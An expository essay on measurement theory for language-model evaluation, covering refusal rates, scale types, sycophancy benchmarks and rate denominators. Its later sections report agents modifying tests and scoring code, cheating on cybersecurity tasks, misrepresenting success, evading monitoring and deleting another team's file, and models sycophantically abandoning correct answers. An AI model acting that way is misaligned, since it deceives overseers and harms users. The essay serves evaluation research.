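# Turning language-model behaviour into measurable quantities

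## What it takes to measure a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that continues a given piece of text, called the prompt. People describe these programs with words they also use for each other, such as sycophantic (too quick to agree or flatter), honest, capable and goal-directed. Evaluation means turning such words into numbers, usually by running the model on a set of prompts and scoring its outputs. Physicists and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about when such a number counts as a measurement, and most of the ideas that evaluators now need come from that argument.

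### "This model refuses too often"

The complaint "this model refuses too often" may well be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which requests the speaker means and what refusal rate they would accept. A model that refuses a tenth of all questions about medicine doses has a different fault from one that refuses a tenth of everything. For questions about doses, an acceptable rate might be the share that a careful pharmacist would decline to answer.

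The settings also affect the result. Most systems choose each next word partly at random, and the operator can turn the randomness up or down, or add standing instructions that the user never sees. Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Some replies give half of what the user wanted, answer a milder question, or lecture for a paragraph and then comply. A human reader and a judge model (a language model that labels or scores the outputs of another) may classify these replies differently. If the refusal rate drops from 12 to 11 per cent, it is unclear whether the change is due to chance, and whether it is the same improvement as a drop from 2 to 1 per cent.

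These gaps are hard to close informally because a model has no single response to a prompt. For a prompt x and settings s it defines a probability distribution p(y | x, s) over possible outputs y, and each run draws one output. Let R(y) equal 1 if output y counts as a refusal and 0 if it does not. The chance of a refusal on that prompt is then

r(x, s) = Σ R(y) · p(y | x, s), summed over all outputs y,

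and the refusal rate over a population D of prompts is the average

θ(D, s, R) = E[ r(x, s) ], with x drawn from D.

An evaluator cannot observe θ directly, so they draw some prompts from D, run each one once or several times, and report the share of refusals as an estimate. With 400 prompts, one run each, and a true rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a measured fall from 10 to 9 per cent could easily be chance. The average also hides how refusals are distributed across prompts. Suppose model A refuses every request with probability 0.1, while model B always refuses one request in ten and never refuses the rest. Both have θ = 0.1. Running the same 400 prompts again would make the estimate for A more precise, but only new prompts would improve the estimate for B.

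In measurement terminology, the *construct* is the property one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, here something like over-caution. The *measurand* is the exact quantity a procedure aims to measure, with its conditions stated. Here it is θ, once D, s and R are specified. The *operationalisation* is the procedure that turns the defined property into readings, including the prompt list, the runs and the labelling guide. A *descriptive metric*, such as "41 refusals in 400", summarises the results on one set of prompts and is not used to infer anything beyond them. A *formal unit* is a defined amount of a quantity that has the same meaning at every point on the scale and that other laboratories can reproduce.

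The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes instrument readings from measurement outcomes, which evaluation reports often blur. A reading describes the final state of the instrument. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an uncertainty, such as 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68 per cent. Getting from a reading to an outcome requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings, so moving from the reading "41 in 400" to the outcome "this model is over-cautious" requires an argument.

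### Order, differences and ratios

Whether one point always represents the same amount depends on the kind of scale. The standard classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure how loud a sound seems. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on the question and ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without spoiling their use.

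| Scale | What one must be able to establish | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals; warmth by touch |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
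| Ratio | Also equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin, length, duration |

Sorting three baths by hand into cool, warm and hot gives only their order. A Celsius thermometer also gives meaningful differences, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Ratios of Celsius temperatures have no physical meaning, because zero is set at the point where water freezes. Water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Ratios on the Kelvin scale do have physical meaning, because it starts from absolute zero. The same temperatures are 333 and 303 in Kelvin, a ratio of about 1.1.

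The distinction between ordinal and interval scores matters when they are averaged. Suppose a grader scores replies as 1 for full help, 2 for partial help and 3 for refusal. Model A gets 1, 1, 3 and model B gets 2, 2, 2. B looks more restrictive because its mean is higher, 2 against 1.67. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, the grader could equally have scored a refusal as 10, which would raise A's mean to 4 and make A look more restrictive. The medians are 1 for A and 2 for B under both codings, so ranking the models by median gives the same result either way.

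Stevens did not want to ban means on ordinal data, since in practice they often lead to useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to any use of his types to guide statistical software, because the practice leaves old criticisms unanswered and ignores decades of work in data analysis. The types are safer as a check on a claim than as a label on a column of data, because one column can support claims of different strength. For example, Stevens put counting foremost among the ratio scales, and a model with 80 refusals on a prompt set refused twice as often as one with 40. But as a measure of caution, the same counts can at best rank the models, because no one has an operation that shows that a rise in refusals from 1 to 2 per cent is as large an increase in caution as a rise from 50 to 51.

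### How temperature got its unit

Temperature once had the same problem, as the philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Touch gives a rough order from cold to hot, and early instruments refined that order. Assigning numbers required fixed points, and the obvious ones turned out to vary. The Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that even the best thermometers of the time differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings of water's boiling point. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Experimenters got a stable point only by specifying the conditions, and they found saturated steam at standard pressure more reliable than boiling water.

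Calibrating a thermometer at two fixed points doesn't establish that its readings between them are right. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked at 0 and 100 and divided evenly in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, we would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a hidden quantity X from a visible quantity Y by a law X = f(Y), but we can't test the law without values of X from another source.

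De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, which ought to give 50. Of the liquids he tried, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But the test assumes that every degree takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton denied. In results from 1847, Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test, that thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3 °C. This did not prove that air thermometers were correct (one with a different gas differed from them by almost 3 °C near 320 °C), but it gave physicists an instrument they could work with. Around 1850 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the new thermodynamics to define an absolute temperature, and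 physicists came to regard gas thermometers as approximations to it. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, call this pattern "epistemic iteration", in which people start from a standard they cannot fully justify, learn enough with it to see its faults, and then correct it.

The history suggests three requirements for a formal unit. First, someone must state what amount counts as one unit, and under what conditions. Second, some operation other than reading off the numbers must show that a step low on the scale equals a step high on it. Third, different laboratories using their own instruments must get the same result for the same object, within a stated uncertainty. Ratios also require a true zero. A percentage point of refusals is a clearly stated amount, and another laboratory with the same prompts, settings and labelling guide can reproduce the figure. But no laboratory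 has an operation to show that each percentage point is an equal step in caution, and a laboratory that wrote its own prompts for "over-caution" would have no particular reason to expect the same number.

### Can the procedure define the property?

A quick way out of the thermometer circle is to define temperature as whatever the mercury thermometer reads. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman applied this approach to all concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, at which all existing gauges broke down. He therefore had to ask what "pressure" meant where no method existed for measuring it. He answered that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". A developer who defines over-refusal as the score on one particular refusal test is an operationalist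 in this sense.

Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that different measuring operations strictly belong to different concepts, which should have different names. Length measured with a ruler, as for a table, would be a different concept from length measured by the travel time of light, as for the distance to the moon. He allowed a shared name, for convenience, where the methods agree over the range that both cover. According to *Operationism again*, Bertrand Russell showed in 1928 that on this principle two rulers would measure two different concepts, and so would two people using the same ruler. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas science aims at a simple and unified account. The worst consequence for evaluation is that a procedure cannot be wrong if it defines the concept, so it makes no sense to ask whether a refusal test captures over-caution.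 Bridgman later conceded that his formula went too far when people took it out of context.

The doctrine did not last, but from the 1950s on psychologists still wrote operational definitions, as provisional tools they expected to revise. For example, one widely used American smell-test kit combines detecting, telling apart and naming odours in a single score, while a European kit tests the three abilities separately. Barwich and Chang ask whether the kits measure one thing in two ways or measure different things. A strict operationalist would need no evidence to answer that they measure different things. Barwich and Chang cite patients who had lost a specific piece of brain tissue and became worse at naming odours, while their threshold for detecting them stayed the same, which is a reason to doubt the single score. When two refusal tests rank models differently, the same kind of inquiry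 is needed to assess their *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measurement of the named construct.

### Is the property a quantity at all?

Even tests that agree closely might all track a property that can be ordered from less to more but doesn't come in amounts. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised this problem in his own discipline for decades. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates the scientific job of showing that an attribute has the structure of a quantity from the instrumental job of building procedures that estimate how much of it there is. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, charges that psychometricians, who work on mental testing, built the procedures without ever testing whether the attributes are quantities, and arranged their textbooks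 so that hardly anyone noticed.

Michell lays much of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under that definition, any consistent scoring scheme counts as measurement, whether or not it reflects an underlying quantity. Psychometricians also applied the theory of scales backwards, routinely rescaling test scores by linear transformations and concluding from this that the scores must lie on an interval scale. Michell argues that the structure of the attribute has to come first, because it determines which transformations are legitimate.

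We can test whether length is additive by laying rods end to end, but we can't do that with two dispositions. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed another test, additive conjoint measurement. For example, the volume of a gas depends on its temperature and pressure. If the *order* of the volumes meets certain conditions as both vary, we can construct additive scales for temperature and pressure without already having a way to measure volume. One condition is that if warming the gas from one temperature to another increases its volume at one pressure, the same warming must do so at every pressure.

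The condition can fail when models take the place of temperatures and types of request take the place of pressures. If model A refuses 20 per cent of medical questions and 5 per cent of security questions, while model B refuses 10 and 15 per cent, then A is more cautious on medicine and B on security. The condition therefore fails, and no single additive scale of caution fits both topics. One can still compute an overall refusal rate, but the ranking then depends on the mix of prompts. A's rate is higher if 70 per cent of the questions are medical (15.5 per cent to 11.5), while B's is higher if 30 per cent are (13.5 to 9.5).

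Item response models treat the chance of a correct answer as a function of the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Defenders of these models say that they do test whether ability is a quantity, because they check whether the model fits the data. Michell replies that test builders usually throw out the questions that fit badly, and that by discarding enough questions they can make a test fit any model, including a purely ordinal one. That seems right about tests built in this way, but good fit can still count as evidence when the questions are fixed beforehand. Michell also doesn't show that mental attributes are *not* quantities. Researchers can meet his minimum demand fairly easily, by saying openly that they are assuming a quantity until it can be tested. And many decisions, such as which of two models to put on a help desk, need only a ranking.

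### Where AI evaluation stands

Most AI evaluators have not yet reached Michell's question. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy on maths problems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable.

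In their post, Keller and colleagues list open research questions without trying to answer them, and many of these apply directly to the refusal complaint. They ask how far results depend on the choice of prompts, how to identify and report uncertainty (some presentations leave out error bars), when a judge model is reliable, and what human or other baseline makes a score interpretable. They also ask how much of a test the model has already seen in training, how to compare several models at once, and whether results from before release predict what happens afterwards.

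In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls for a common theory for such work, drawing on the mathematics of scales and probability, metrology (the science of measurement and its standards) and psychometrics. He sorts current AI numbers by Stevens's scale types. A leaderboard gives an order, a capability score from an item response model might also give meaningful intervals, and training time, energy use and parameter count have true zeros, so their ratios are meaningful too. He also divides an AI system into layers, from hardware, which engineers can already measure in watts and seconds, up to behaviour and alignment with human values, which researchers have to infer from indirect signs.

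Perrier's most usable suggestion is that anyone who reports a measurement should declare four things: the objects and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. For refusals over a fixed population of prompts, the objects are models with the relation "refuses at least as often as", the numbers run from 0 to 1, the mapping is θ, and no transformation is allowed, because a probability has a fixed zero and a fixed maximum. If the same results are reported as a measure of caution, any transformation that keeps the order is allowed, so claims that one model is twice as cautious as another, or that two improvements are equal, are no longer meaningful. Perrier only outlines this approach and has not applied it to any model. He expects trouble from systems that change with further training, from closed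 models that show outsiders only their outputs, and from attributes on which models have no consistent order. He also counts the choice of scale type for each attribute among the major unsolved problems.

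## From a vague property to events that can be counted

An evaluator has to decide which events count towards a rate before estimating it. The event was fairly obvious for "this model refuses too often", but a model can flatter or demean people in many ways, so two evaluators who start from the same word often count different things.

### Four levels, from an idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe a way to make this choice openly, which they adapted from the social scientists Adcock and Collier (2001). It has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The *measurement instruments* are the annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that produce numbers, and the *measurements* are those numbers. The systematised concept and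 a stated population together define the measurand, and the instruments are the operationalisation.

Four processes connect the levels. The evaluator narrows the idea to a definition (systematisation), builds the instruments (operationalisation), runs them on data (application) and checks the results (interrogation). These checks can lead the evaluator back to any earlier step.

The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". An evaluator measuring how much of this text a chatbot produces first picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then pick a definition, such as text with dehumanising or offensive associations, or text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two readers could still apply that definition differently, so the evaluator turns to research in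 fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns that readers can identify in the text. Such text may equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease, ascribe object-like qualities to its members, or call for treating them like animals.

Each pattern gets an *indicator*, here a whole number that records how often the pattern occurs in one output. If n_k(y) is the count for pattern k in output y, the amount of demeaning text in y is

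A(y) = Σ n_k(y), summed over the patterns k.

An output that compares a group to vermin twice and to a disease once scores 3. Every occurrence counts equally, so a call to treat people like animals adds as much as a remark that likens them to furniture. Longer replies also have more room for these patterns. A(y) is a sound count of patterns, but it can at best rank texts by how demeaning they are.

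After defining the property, the evaluator operationalises it, first choosing who will read and label the outputs. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have experience of them, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training. The evaluator then writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, trains the readers, runs pilots, and sets a rule for combining the labels.

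To count events, a developer first has to choose which outputs to examine. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users will see should sample from typical use, while one designing a filter may prefer outputs provoked by hostile users. Sampling is harder for a chatbot that nobody has used yet. The developer can't simply replay messages from another chatbot's users, because what people type depends on the replies they got. Simulated users are a common substitute, but the developer then has to check that they behave like real ones.

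Interrogation means looking for faults in both the definition and its implementation (Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity). A colleague may notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. People with disabilities may object that the list omits calling them "inspirational". An audit may find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum. The first two are gaps in the definition, which people can point out without reading any code if the definition has been written down. Benchmark developers often skip that step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

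### Two definitions of sycophancy

Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people for personal gain. As Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition because they usually can't observe one. They instead define sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, but they disagree about which pattern.

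The early empirical work dealt largely with facts and stated opinions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one test they asked a question with a known answer, challenged the reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted how often the assistants changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They also counted needless apologies, and found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another, they added a tentative user opinion to the question ("but I'm really not sure") and compared accuracy with and without it. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

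This approach doesn't help with someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with their mother, because they may never state a claim that could be false. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. Their benchmark covers four forms of it: validating the user's feelings, giving vague guidance instead of clear advice, accepting the user's framing of the problem, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. For each of the first three, a judge model labels every reply 1 or 0, and the score over a set P of prompts is

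S = (1/|P|) Σ [ s(model's reply to p) − s(human reply to p) ], summed over the prompts p in P.

In response to 3,027 requests for advice, eleven models validated the user in 72 per cent of replies on average, compared with 22 per cent of human replies. They avoided direct guidance in 84 per cent of replies, compared with 21 per cent for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for humans.

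Both studies subtract a baseline, but a score of zero means something different in each. In Sharma and colleagues' accuracy test, it means that the user's opinion makes no difference on average. In Cheng and colleagues' study, it means that the model affirms people as often as the human respondents did. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies for 3,777 Reddit statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, so they set the baseline to 0.5. Models left the assumption unchallenged in 86 per cent of cases, which gives a score of 0.36. With a baseline of 0, which Cheng and colleagues also offer, the same replies score 0.86.

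Cheng and colleagues' moral test needs no human baseline. They took 1,591 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all cases where the forum had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. On average, models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs. A model that is lenient with everyone or trusts whoever tells the story would do that, but one with unusual but consistent morals wouldn't. When the posts were rewritten in the third person, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and Llama-70B's rose from 67 to 68. If deference to the *user* were the main cause, taking the user out of the story should have made more difference.

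### Whether the measures agree

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a checkable error. Only one covered implicit deference to a user's abilities or status.

Different kinds of tests can rank models in opposite orders. SycEval, a benchmark that counts changed answers under increasingly forceful objections, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Gemini, so this reversal is weak evidence on its own. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running three tests on the same saved copies of three open models. The table gives the scores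 in per cent for each base model, which has learned only to continue text, and for the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and replies. The opinion test comes from earlier work by Perez and colleagues.

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Giving up a correct answer after an objection | 65.9 → 53.4 | 78.4 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 50.9 |
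| Perez | Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 84.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Validating, vague advice, accepting the framing | 41.2 → 76.6 | 52.9 → 83.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 |

By the first test, fine-tuning makes all three models less sycophantic. By the other two, it makes them all more so.

Even studies that share a definition can conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open checkpoints and found that base models rarely back down from an answer when challenged, whereas all the later checkpoints sometimes do. On Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval, the base models gave up correct answers most often. One possible reason is that a base model has had no training in conversation, so its answer may change just because the subject comes up again. A plain count of changed answers includes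 these accidental changes unless the evaluator also checks how often answers change after a neutral remark.

Researchers also disagree about what "sycophancy" means. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.960, mostly because the panel was so large. By the standard formula, an average over three such experts would reach about 0.40. Some of the measured disagreement may come from experts who rate everything more strictly than others do, because this statistic counts that as disagreement too.

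Annotators agree more when the questions are narrower. After a pilot round to discuss disagreements, three annotators labelled 450 examples for Cheng and colleagues, and their agreement beyond chance was at least 0.70 on each form of sycophancy. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that people who disagree about what "sycophantic" covers can agree on whether a reply validates someone's feelings.

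In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) object that Cheng and colleagues took their categories from theory without checking that readers perceive them as distinct. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read chatbot conversations and rate statements about the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, so a single total combines a trait readers liked with one they disliked.

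### One definition as a formula

For factual questions, we can write the definition exactly and build the neutral comparison into it. Take a population D of questions, and attach to each question x a false claim c. Then

S(D) = E[ P(model endorses c | x, user asserts c) − P(model endorses c | x, neutral prompt) ], with x drawn from D.

The following numbers are invented. They show one model, A, on four equally common types of question.

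| Type of question | Neutral prompt | User asserts the claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| Common misconception | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Obscure fact | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| Notorious hoax | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.39 | +0.18 |

Model A endorses 39 per cent of false claims when users assert them and 21 per cent when they don't, so its score is the difference, 0.18. If model B endorses 30 per cent when users assert them and 5 per cent when they don't, its score is 0.25. B scores higher despite endorsing fewer false claims, because the user's assertion changes its answers more. The subtraction removes errors that the model would make even if the user hadn't asserted the claim, as with the common misconception.

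Estimating these probabilities takes repeated runs. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) drew 20 replies per prompt, because a model that gives way one time in five will seem never to do so if the evaluator looks only at its most likely reply.

The subtraction does not remove the effects of other differences between the two prompts. SycEval compared objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards, and attributed the difference in results to timing. Gupta and colleagues found that, at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named a specific alternative answer, so they wrote a late version that did too. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14 to 50 percentage points. With naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions they tested.

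The formula has the same weakness if the neutral prompt leaves out the claim altogether, because the two prompts then differ both in whether the claim appears and in whether the *user* believes it. A third prompt can separate these effects by attributing the claim to someone else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses wordings such as "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was", followed by the option. Suppose model A endorses 31 per cent of the claims in that form (again an invented number). Then 10 of its 18 points come from attributing the claim to anyone at all, and the other 8 from attributing it to the user in particular. *BASIL* (2025), which introduces a framework for telling sycophancy from rational belief updating, reports that a user's belief also shifts real models' stated probabilities more than a third party's does.

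Some changes of answer may also be reasonable. A person with no idea of the answer to an obscure question would give some weight to what someone else thinks. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only changes on questions that the model first answered correctly as "true sycophancy", and calls the rest "uninformed deference". Across six languages, models tended to show more true sycophancy in the languages where they were more accurate. But under this rule, the set of questions differs between models and between languages. Where accuracy is higher, the set may include more questions that the model only just gets right, and those answers may be easier to overturn.

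*BASIL* instead compares the model's shift with the shift that the rules of probability require. By that standard, some models shift too little in response to new evidence, and deference to the user can move them closer to the correct probability for the wrong reason.

Because D contains only false claims, a model that contradicts every user gets an excellent score, so an evaluator should also run the test with true claims. The average can also hide changes in opposite directions, such as model A's drop on the hoax.

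### What 445 benchmarks did

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark developers take such care. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

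Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The review gives inconsistent figures for convenience sampling, which means choosing test items because they are easy to get. Its results section says 12.3 per cent of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0 per cent partly, but its recommendations put the total at 27.0 per cent. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

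These shares are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement beyond chance on the 46 that the team reviewed twice was moderate, averaging 0.52. They also leave out company benchmarks that were never peer reviewed. Still, 16 per cent is low enough that reviewer error could not plausibly change the conclusion that the practice is uncommon.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

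1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of test items.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it names.

For the sycophancy formula, the first would mean stating whether deference on unfamiliar questions counts, and the second would mean adding the third-party prompt. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and suggest that developers explain the ones they skip. They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and find it generally valid as a test of school maths, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

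### Measuring before the definition is settled

It can be reasonable to start with a rough metric, as the makers of early thermometers did. Sycophancy research began in much the same way. Sharma and colleagues started with a loose notion, models that seek human approval in unwanted ways, and ran four quite different tests. Later researchers drew finer distinctions partly because they had those results to argue about. If researchers had insisted on a settled definition in 2023, they might have produced a worse one, or no data at all.

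Wallach and colleagues reply to a cruder version of this view, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They answer that this is no longer good enough once people rely on the systems in the real world, and that a common procedure would show when two results are comparable. They tell evaluators who say they already think about their assumptions that writing them down should then be easy and may turn up some they had missed. They also think checking an instrument against labelled data isn't enough, because it tests validity in one narrow sense. Some evaluators say that their work isn't social science, and Wallach and colleagues answer that many of the properties being measured are closely tied to people and society. Others say they have no time to talk to social scientists. The reply is that anyone can use the framework alone, though outside advice is probably a good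 idea for high-stakes uses. Wallach and colleagues agree that adoption would be a lot of work ("Correct"), and add that any other way of improving evaluations would be too.

Evaluators can still start with a rough metric. Wallach and colleagues expect them to revise the definition repeatedly in light of cost and feasibility. The definition can be provisional, as long as the evaluator writes it down and reports the result under a name no broader than the test. "Gave up 53 per cent of its correct answers under these objections" is a useful finding about SmolLM3 even if nobody agrees on what sycophancy is. "Fine-tuning made it less sycophantic" is a broader claim, and two of Yang and colleagues' three tests suggest the opposite.

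## Rates, denominators and the errors of the judge

Most behavioural metrics are rates, like the refusal rate, and people who quote a rate often leave out the denominator. SmolLM3's 53 per cent, for example, is a share of the questions that the model first answered correctly. Dividing the same count by all the questions would give a smaller figure.

### A share of what

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 conversations with a chatbot, each containing ten replies. In 200 of the 1,000 replies, the chatbot responds to a user who has just said something false. It goes along with the false claim in 30 of those replies, which are spread across 20 conversations. The rate is 3 per cent of all replies, 15 per cent of replies to a false claim and 20 per cent of conversations.

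The rate per opportunity is best for comparing two chatbots whose users make different numbers of mistakes. The rate per conversation shows how many conversations are affected, but it rises as conversations get longer. If every reply had an independent 3 per cent chance of going wrong, 26 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 78 per cent of fifty-reply conversations.

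The choice of denominator can matter a great deal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes figures from people who compete to break models' safeguards. They succeeded in 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts, but 26 per cent of the participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. The average participant made about 1,260 attempts. If every attempt had the same 2.8 per cent chance, practically anyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once. Instead, all the successes came from about a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 each. A company worried about determined attackers would therefore learn little from the rate per attempt.

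Reports on cheating by AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools) use at least four denominators. Researchers call this cheating *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks while violating its intent. In examples from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), agents modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. This share of models tends to grow with more testing, because a model that cheats once in a thousand runs will eventually be counted.

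In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but only 26.1 per cent of runs passed without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4 per cent of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 per cent with an earlier NIST audit, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs. The 15.4 per cent is the fairer comparison, but it is still about fifty times the NIST figure, so the difference in denominators explains only a small part of the gap. The two audits also differed in other ways.

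Some percentages have no usable denominator. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and labels 6.0 per cent of them as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many sessions went unreported, so the figure can't show how often agents cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, instead started from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share.

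### What Gray Swan's cheating rates mean

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, scores 20 models on cheating. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Faisal describes the scores as shares of *scenarios*, but that can't be right, because Astra scored 0.8 per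 cent and the smallest possible share of 25 scenarios above zero is 4 per cent.

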